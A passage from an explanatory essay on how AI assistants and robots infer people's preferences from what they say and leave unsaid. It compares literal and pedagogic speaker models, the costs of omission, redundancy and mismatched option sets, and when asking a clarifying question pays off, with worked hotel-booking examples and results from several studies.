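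Some newer tests can't detect this problem because language models also simulate the users. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes GOOD, a system that keeps a changing list of possible goals and compares them in pairs to decide which best fit the conversation. It did better than systems without such a list at grocery shopping, household tasks and programming. But the users were simulated, and people helped only to check the automatic scoring. A simulated user may leave out exactly what another language model would predict a person leaves out.

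Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What*, used existing collections of shopping dialogues instead. For each item, their system compares how likely the shopper's last message would be if they wanted the item with how likely it would be if they didn't. This can extract information even from a vague reply such as "Any other options?" With this comparison, the system's top recommendation was right 38.8 per cent of the time on one collection and 39.4 per cent on another. Without it, the figures were 31.9 and 34.0 per cent. However, the system first reduces each message to an intention and a few details, so it could lose the difference between "ideally blue" and "it has to be blue".

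Language models also make assumptions about speakers when they follow instructions directly. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three models on instructions that left out a detail. When the speaker relied on context to supply it, GPT filled the gap as intended 98 per cent of the time, Claude 92 per cent and Gemini 89 per cent. When feedback suggested that the speaker was more literal and the usual inference was probably wrong, the models still made that inference 79, 92 and 70 per cent of the time, respectively. Some people also keep making it, though with less confidence, while others start to guess. A model that still assumes a speaker is Gricean after evidence to the contrary will repeatedly misjudge what that person wants in the same way.

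Other systems combine language with other evidence. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a robot learns from a person's demonstrations as well as their instructions, and a language model uses the demonstrations to clarify ambiguous instructions. The language model also infers from the instruction which aspects of the situation matter, and the robot learns to ignore the rest. If the person forgot to mention something important, the robot could learn to ignore that too, as if the person didn't care about it.

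The method in *From Weights to Words* (2026) lets people catch such errors. After a person chooses between two options, the system states in plain language what it would infer from the choice, and the person can confirm, remove or change each statement. These corrections influence the fitted preferences. This is similar to Ben sending Ana a photograph of the carton. But the statements cover only the kinds of preference the system has already identified, so a person may see nothing wrong with them even when the thing they care about most is missing.

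## What a wrong speaker model does to inferred preferences

Every system in those tests relied on a speaker model that people departed from in some way. A listener who overestimates how much a speaker chose their words to inform will read too much into a message, and one who underestimates this will learn less from it than they could.

### Reading too much and reading too little

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared these two mistakes. In their example, a robot watches where a person walks to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. A literal person, who only wants to get somewhere, takes the grass half the time if it is allowed. A pedagogic person, who wants to teach the robot, always takes the grass if it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes a literal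 person, it should put the chance that grass is allowed at one third. If it assumes a pedagogic person, it should conclude that grass is not allowed. Staying off the grass is like leaving a feature out of a request, which a robot would treat as conclusive only if it assumed a pedagogic person.

Let $U(H,R)$ be the payoff that a human *H* and a robot *R* share, such as the accuracy of the robot's guess. $H_0$ is the literal human and $R_0$ is the robot that does best with $H_0$. $H_1$ is the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with $R_0$ as the literal human does. $R_1$ is the robot that does best with $H_1$. Milli and Dragan rank the four pairs, here from worst to best:

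$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. $U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0)$, because no robot does better with $H_0$ than $R_0$.
2. $U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0)$, because $H_1$ does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does.
3. $U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$, because no robot does better with $H_1$ than $R_1$.

The robot has the wrong model of the human when $R_1$ treats a literal person ($H_0$) as a teacher and when $R_0$ takes a teacher ($H_1$) literally. By the theorem, the second error never leads to a worse result than the first. The theorem doesn't show how large the difference is, and it assumes that people behave exactly like one of the two models.

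Milli and Dragan also tested the ranking on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment by Ho and others. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would see their route, and also earned the learner's points.

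As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed people were teaching (the pedagogic robot) did worse with people who were not trying to teach than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model, so the problem was that real people behaved differently. The literal model described 30 per cent of the people who were supposed to be teaching better than the pedagogic model did. Simulating this mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal robot's. The pedagogic robot was still ahead in that simulation, so people must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways too.

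These data are movements in a grid. The case for assuming that people mean to inform is stronger for speech, because people usually speak to tell somebody something, whereas they walk for many reasons. In the mushroom experiment by Sumers and colleagues, even listeners with a fixed assumption about the speaker's horizon beat the literal listener. The theorem is a reason to be careful about how much to infer from language, but it doesn't show that a system should take every request literally.

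### Better predictions and worse inferences

Improving the speaker model does not always improve the inferred preferences. Milli and Dragan give an example with nine observations, which we can treat as messages from three people who want A and six who want B. Both models in the table make the same correct predictions about people who want A, but their predictions about people who want B differ.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
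|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by people who want A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sent by people who want B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First model's prediction for B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model's prediction for B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model predicts better, making the nine messages four times as probable as the second does. But messages 1 and 3 reveal what the sender wants under either model, so only message 2 tests the inference. Two of the three people who sent it wanted B. Starting from even odds, the first model gives B a probability of one half and the second gives it two thirds. The probability of getting all nine people right is 0.125 with the first model and 0.148 with the second. (The paper's formula for the second figure has an extra factor of 2/3, but its tables give 0.148.)

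The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly. It infers preferences less accurately only because both models start from even odds, when twice as many people want B. The second model's mistake happens to offset that error. With the right starting odds, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128. Anyone who improves a speaker model should therefore also check the prior.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the model can ruin the inference when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of observations, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong. However, this person has to depart from the model at precisely the observed actions, which is unlikely to happen by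 chance.

They also prove a more reassuring result:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)$$

$\theta^*$ is the weights in the person's reward function, and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred weights. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's actual behaviour $\pi^*$ diverges from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving the divergence halves the upper limit on the expected squared error. The result requires the probabilities of actions to change smoothly with the weights, and *c* measures how strongly this condition holds. Roughly, an option that becomes less attractive as a weight increases must not become more attractive again as the weight increases further.

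Hong and colleagues also found that the inferred rewards improved as the assumed behaviour came closer to the real behaviour, both with simulated biases and with demonstrations from 10 people who played a moon-landing game. This is consistent with Milli and Dragan's example, because an upper limit on the error can fall even if a particular improvement in the assumed behaviour makes the inference worse.

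### An invented hotel guest

None of these studies compares the departures that speakers make from Grice's maxim, but an invented example can show how they differ. Suppose a hotel guest cares about each feature of a room with probability 0.5. The ideal speaker mentions a feature 90 per cent of the time if she cares about it and 5 per cent of the time if she doesn't. When she says nothing about quiet, a listener who assumes this speaker should put the chance that she cares about it at

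$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 9.5\%$$

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a guest cares about a feature, and assumes that speakers mention 90 per cent of the features they care about and 5 per cent of those they don't. If the guest doesn't mention the feature, the listener puts the chance that she cares at 9.5 per cent. But if real speakers mention only half of what they care about, the right figure is 34.5 per cent. If the guest does mention the feature, the listener puts the chance that she cares at 94.7 per cent. But if real speakers mention 30 per cent of what they don't care about, and still mention 90 per cent of what they do, the right figure is 75 per cent.

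Suppose the guest has mentioned 3 features and left 20 unmentioned. The table shows the error for each feature multiplied by the number of features, for one departure at a time. It also shows the results for a guest who cares about each feature with probability 0.1.

| Prior | Departure | Listener's figure | Right figure | Features affected | Features misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Omission | 9.5% | 34.5% | 20 | 5.0 |
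| 0.5 | Redundancy | 94.7% | 75.0% | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | Omission | 1.2% | 5.5% | 20 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | Redundancy | 66.7% | 25.0% | 3 | 1.25 |

In the first row, the listener expects the guest to care about 1.9 of the 20 unmentioned features, but the correct number is 6.9. Omission does about eight times as much damage as redundancy when the prior is 0.5, but redundancy does more when the prior is 0.1. They do equal damage at a prior of about 0.14. Redundancy matters more at low priors because a guest who cares about few features has few wishes to leave out and many features she doesn't care about but could mention.

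The number of unmentioned features matters because the listener repeats the same small error for each one. When three features are mentioned and the prior is 0.5, omission does more damage than redundancy once there are at least three unmentioned features. With a prior of 0.1, there must be at least 29. Omission therefore matters more when the reward function covers many features, even if each unstated preference is unlikely.

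The table also weights every error equally, although the two departures cause opposite mistakes. Omission makes the listener overlook wishes, while redundancy makes the listener cater to wishes the guest doesn't have. Even with a prior of 0.1, omission is worse if overlooking a wish is at least one and a half times as bad as catering to a false one. Few guests need a room without steps, but a room with steps can make the whole booking useless for those who do.

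The illustrative counts of 3 and 20 fit the lower prior better than a prior of 0.5, because a guest who cares about half of 23 features and mentions half of those would still mention about six. We can avoid choosing counts by averaging the listener's squared error over everything a speaker might say. This error is the squared difference between the listener's probability that the guest cares about a feature and the truth, which is 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. With a prior of 0.5, a listener who ignores the guest's words and always says 50 per cent has an average squared error of 0.25.

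| Speaker | Listener knows the speaker's habits | Listener assumes the ideal speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Mentions half of what she cares about | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Mentions 30% of what she doesn't care about | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Does both | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Omission is again worse than redundancy. If the guest does both, a listener who assumes the ideal speaker does worse than one who ignores her words. With a prior of 0.1, redundancy alone has this effect.

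When the guest only leaves things out, nearly three quarters of the increase in error remains even if the listener knows her habits. By contrast, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that when simulated people's actions were biased, assuming the wrong kind of bias did far more harm than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A robot that assumes the person can see both will think the nearby reward is almost as good. If the robot knows the person is short-sighted, the route is still useful evidence about the rewards they could see. An omission gives the listener much less evidence, however well the listener understands why people omit things.

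### Which omissions do the most harm

The example treats all features alike, but people often leave out what seems obvious to them, as Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. Suppose 90 per cent of guests care about clean sheets, and guests mention them 5 per cent of the time whether they care or not. A guest's silence is then no evidence either way, so the listener's estimate that the guest cares should stay at 90 per cent. A listener who expects guests who care to mention sheets 90 per cent of the time would lower that estimate to 49 per cent. This is a larger error than any single omission causes in the table above. Defaults can prevent it, but only for wishes that nearly everyone shares.

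How much an error matters also depends on whether it changes what the listener does. Paying extra for a quiet room is worthwhile if the chance that the guest cares, multiplied by the harm a noisy night would do her (valued in money), is more than the extra price. The harm must therefore exceed 2.9 times the extra price if that chance is 34.5 per cent, and 10.5 times if it is 9.5 per cent. A listener who assumes the ideal speaker makes the wrong choice whenever the harm falls between these two thresholds. For a feature she has mentioned, the thresholds are only 1.06 and 1.33 times the extra price, so the listener would usually make the same choice with either figure.

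The harm can be greater still when a system trades unmentioned features for mentioned ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a machine that optimises a goal containing only some of the things a person values. They prove that if all the things the person values compete for limited resources and the machine settles on a final state, it pushes whatever the goal omits to its minimum. If the omitted things can fall far enough and the gains from the others diminish, the person is eventually worse off than at the start.

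In their example, the designer of a recommendation system values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, varied content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best mix sets each at 5, for a total of 20. A system that considers only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for the other two, for a total of 14.1. Similarly, an assistant looking for a cheap room in the centre will tend to choose a noisy one, because quiet rooms there cost more. If the assistant still assigns a 9.5 per cent chance to the guest caring about quiet, it will give quiet some weight, so the damage should be smaller than if it ignored quiet completely.

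### When speaker and listener have different options in mind

Egocentric wording causes another kind of error, because the listener may compare the speaker's choice with options the speaker never considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. The shopper didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

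Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids. They gave the robot a list of possible routes that differed from the person's, and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that had the correct list. When both lists included the best route, the average loss was close to zero. When only the robot's list included the best route, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's list also contained all of the person's options, and 2.06 if some of those were missing. A few very bad cases account for much of the 2.06 average, since the median loss was zero and the largest was 24.7.

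In the worst cases, the person chose the best of a poor set of options, that choice was the worst on the robot's list, and the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. A request could mislead an assistant in the same way. Suppose a guest who dislikes noise has seen only two hotels, the Station with a noise level of 5 and the Harbour with a noise level of 4. She asks for "somewhere like the Harbour", but the assistant's list contains the Harbour and two quieter hotels, with noise levels of 1 and 2.

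We can assume that the guest chooses among hotels with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{noise}}$ if she dislikes noise and $e^{\text{noise}}$ if she likes it, and that the assistant starts with even odds. Using her two hotels, the assistant should conclude that there is a 73 per cent chance she dislikes noise, but using its own three, it concludes that there is a 96 per cent chance she likes it.

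Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a long list of options, which makes the worst case less likely. But adding the Station to the assistant's list lowers the 96 per cent only to 88, because the assistant still assumes she passed over two quiet hotels. Their other suggestion, checking the list with the person, works better here. The assistant could ask which hotels she has looked at.

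A mismatch in options can therefore do the most damage for a single message, because it can reverse the inferred preference. Omission probably does more damage in total, since it affects nearly every request and every feature that a request leaves out. Redundancy usually does the least, but it does more than omission when people care about few features, the list of features is short, and overlooking a wish does little harm. This ranking depends on the invented rates, and nobody has measured all three departures in people expressing their own preferences.

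### Drawing weaker conclusions from silence

The simplest fix is to assume that speakers leave out more. If the listener assumes that guests mention only half of what they care about, then not mentioning a wish lowers the chance that a guest has it from 50 per cent to 34.5 per cent, rather than to 9.5 per cent. Guests don't have to do anything extra.

A listener who allows for omissions learns less from people who mention everything they care about. If the guest is an ideal speaker, this listener expects her to care about five too many of the 20 unmentioned features and may pay for things she doesn't want. The average squared error rises from 0.07 to 0.10. The opposite mistake, assuming an ideal speaker when the guest leaves out half of what she cares about, raises it from 0.19 to 0.23. Too much caution therefore adds slightly less error here than too much confidence, in line with Milli and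 Dragan's ranking.

A cautious listener still has to decide what to do about features the speaker didn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a machine can safely improve what a person mentioned if it keeps everything else as it was. An assistant booking a room for a guest could look for one like her last, changing only what she asked for. But it would need to know which features to keep constant, and the list of things a person might care about is long and mostly unknown. The assistant also wouldn't fix problems with the last room that she forgot to mention.

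### Allowing for different kinds of speaker

People vary so much that no single rate of omission or redundancy fits everyone. A listener can instead consider several kinds of speaker and use the messages to judge which kind is talking. One listener in the mushroom experiment did this by inferring the guide's horizon.

Human listeners also adjust to the speaker. According to *A model of rational interlocutors*, Gardner and others found that listeners stopped treating an adjective such as "tall" as a sign of a contrast when a speaker described things badly, even though nobody had told them anything about the speaker. In another study the paper reviews, a speaker looked in a refrigerator and mentioned bananas and apples but not pears. Participants attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker was non-native.

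But messages alone may not reveal how much somebody leaves out. A guest who cares about half of all features, mentions half of those and adds 5 per cent of the rest will mention 27.5 per cent of features. An ideal speaker who cares about 26 per cent of features will mention about as many. To tell them apart, the listener needs other evidence, such as which rooms the guest rejects or what she complains about afterwards. A system has to collect this evidence for each person, and has none when that person first uses it. Milli and Dragan also found that their pedagogic robot did no better when it used a mixture of the two models, even though the mixture predicted people's behaviour much better.

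### Letting words apply by degrees

Speaker models with graded word meanings mainly help to account for redundant words. A listener who uses the model by Degen and colleagues can expect more colour words in varied displays and treat those words as weaker evidence of a preference. This could stop an assistant from assuming that somebody who asks for "the hotel with the blue front" cares about the building's colour.

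This repair requires a reliability value for each kind of word, and the fitted values have differed between experiments. It also removes little of the error caused by omissions. For a guest who leaves out half of what she cares about, a perfect correction reduces the average squared error from 0.23 to 0.19. For a guest whose only departure is mentioning 30 per cent of what she doesn't care about, it reduces the error from 0.18 to 0.16.

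### Asking a question

Only a question can recover the information that the guest left out. Its value is how much better the listener can expect to do after hearing the answer than by choosing now. Suppose a quiet room costs an extra $20, and a noisy night is as bad as losing $40 for a guest who cares about noise. If the chance that she cares is 34.5 per cent, booking the quiet room without asking is not worthwhile. Asking would let the listener book it only when she cares, saving $20 each time, so the question is worth $6.90. A listener who puts the chance at 9.5 per cent because of a wrong speaker model would value the question at only $1.90. If answering takes the guest $3 worth of effort, that listener won't ask, and so won't get the answer that would correct its mistake.

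People seem to decide whether to ask a question in roughly this way. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose how to respond in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants asked about the customer's preferences more often when these were uncertain and there were many drinks to list. With few drinks, they tended to list them all. In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to ask before carrying out an instruction. Uncertainty raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, and the risk of a serious mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door, added another 4 or 5. But people were no more likely to ask when there were three possible actions than when there were two, so they didn't calculate the value of a question very precisely.

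*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into an assistant called REVOIR. In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's hidden preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answer afterwards. Asking less suits a draft reply, but not a booking that a guest can't easily correct once she has arrived. The users in these tests were language models, and REVOIR relied on its own speaker model to predict their answers.

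Pranav M R and colleagues tested their method with 76 people. Each participant described a photograph so that an assistant could recreate it, then answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The researchers had trained one version of the assistant with simulated users, rewarding it for recovering details that they had removed from a description. Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained version and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained version's pictures improved more. Its rounds also took less time, 440 seconds compared with 534. But its questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so participants had more to read and write in total. They could also look at the photograph throughout, which makes answering much easier than it is for someone who has yet to form a preference.

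*Asking What Matters* (2026) tested models on software tasks with simulated users and found that performance often levelled off or fell as the models asked more questions, because some answers were irrelevant or unusable. Its trained model asked 3.0 questions on average and did as well as GPT-5, which asked 5.1.

Questions also resolve only a few of the features a speaker leaves unmentioned. Across both versions of the assistant, the median participant in the study by Pranav M R and colleagues answered three questions per round. If the hotel guest answers three about her 20 unmentioned features, the listener must still guess the other 17. If it assumes the ideal speaker, it will misjudge 4.2 features instead of 5.0. The listener would do better to draw weaker conclusions from silence first, and then use its few questions on the features where a mistake would harm the guest most.
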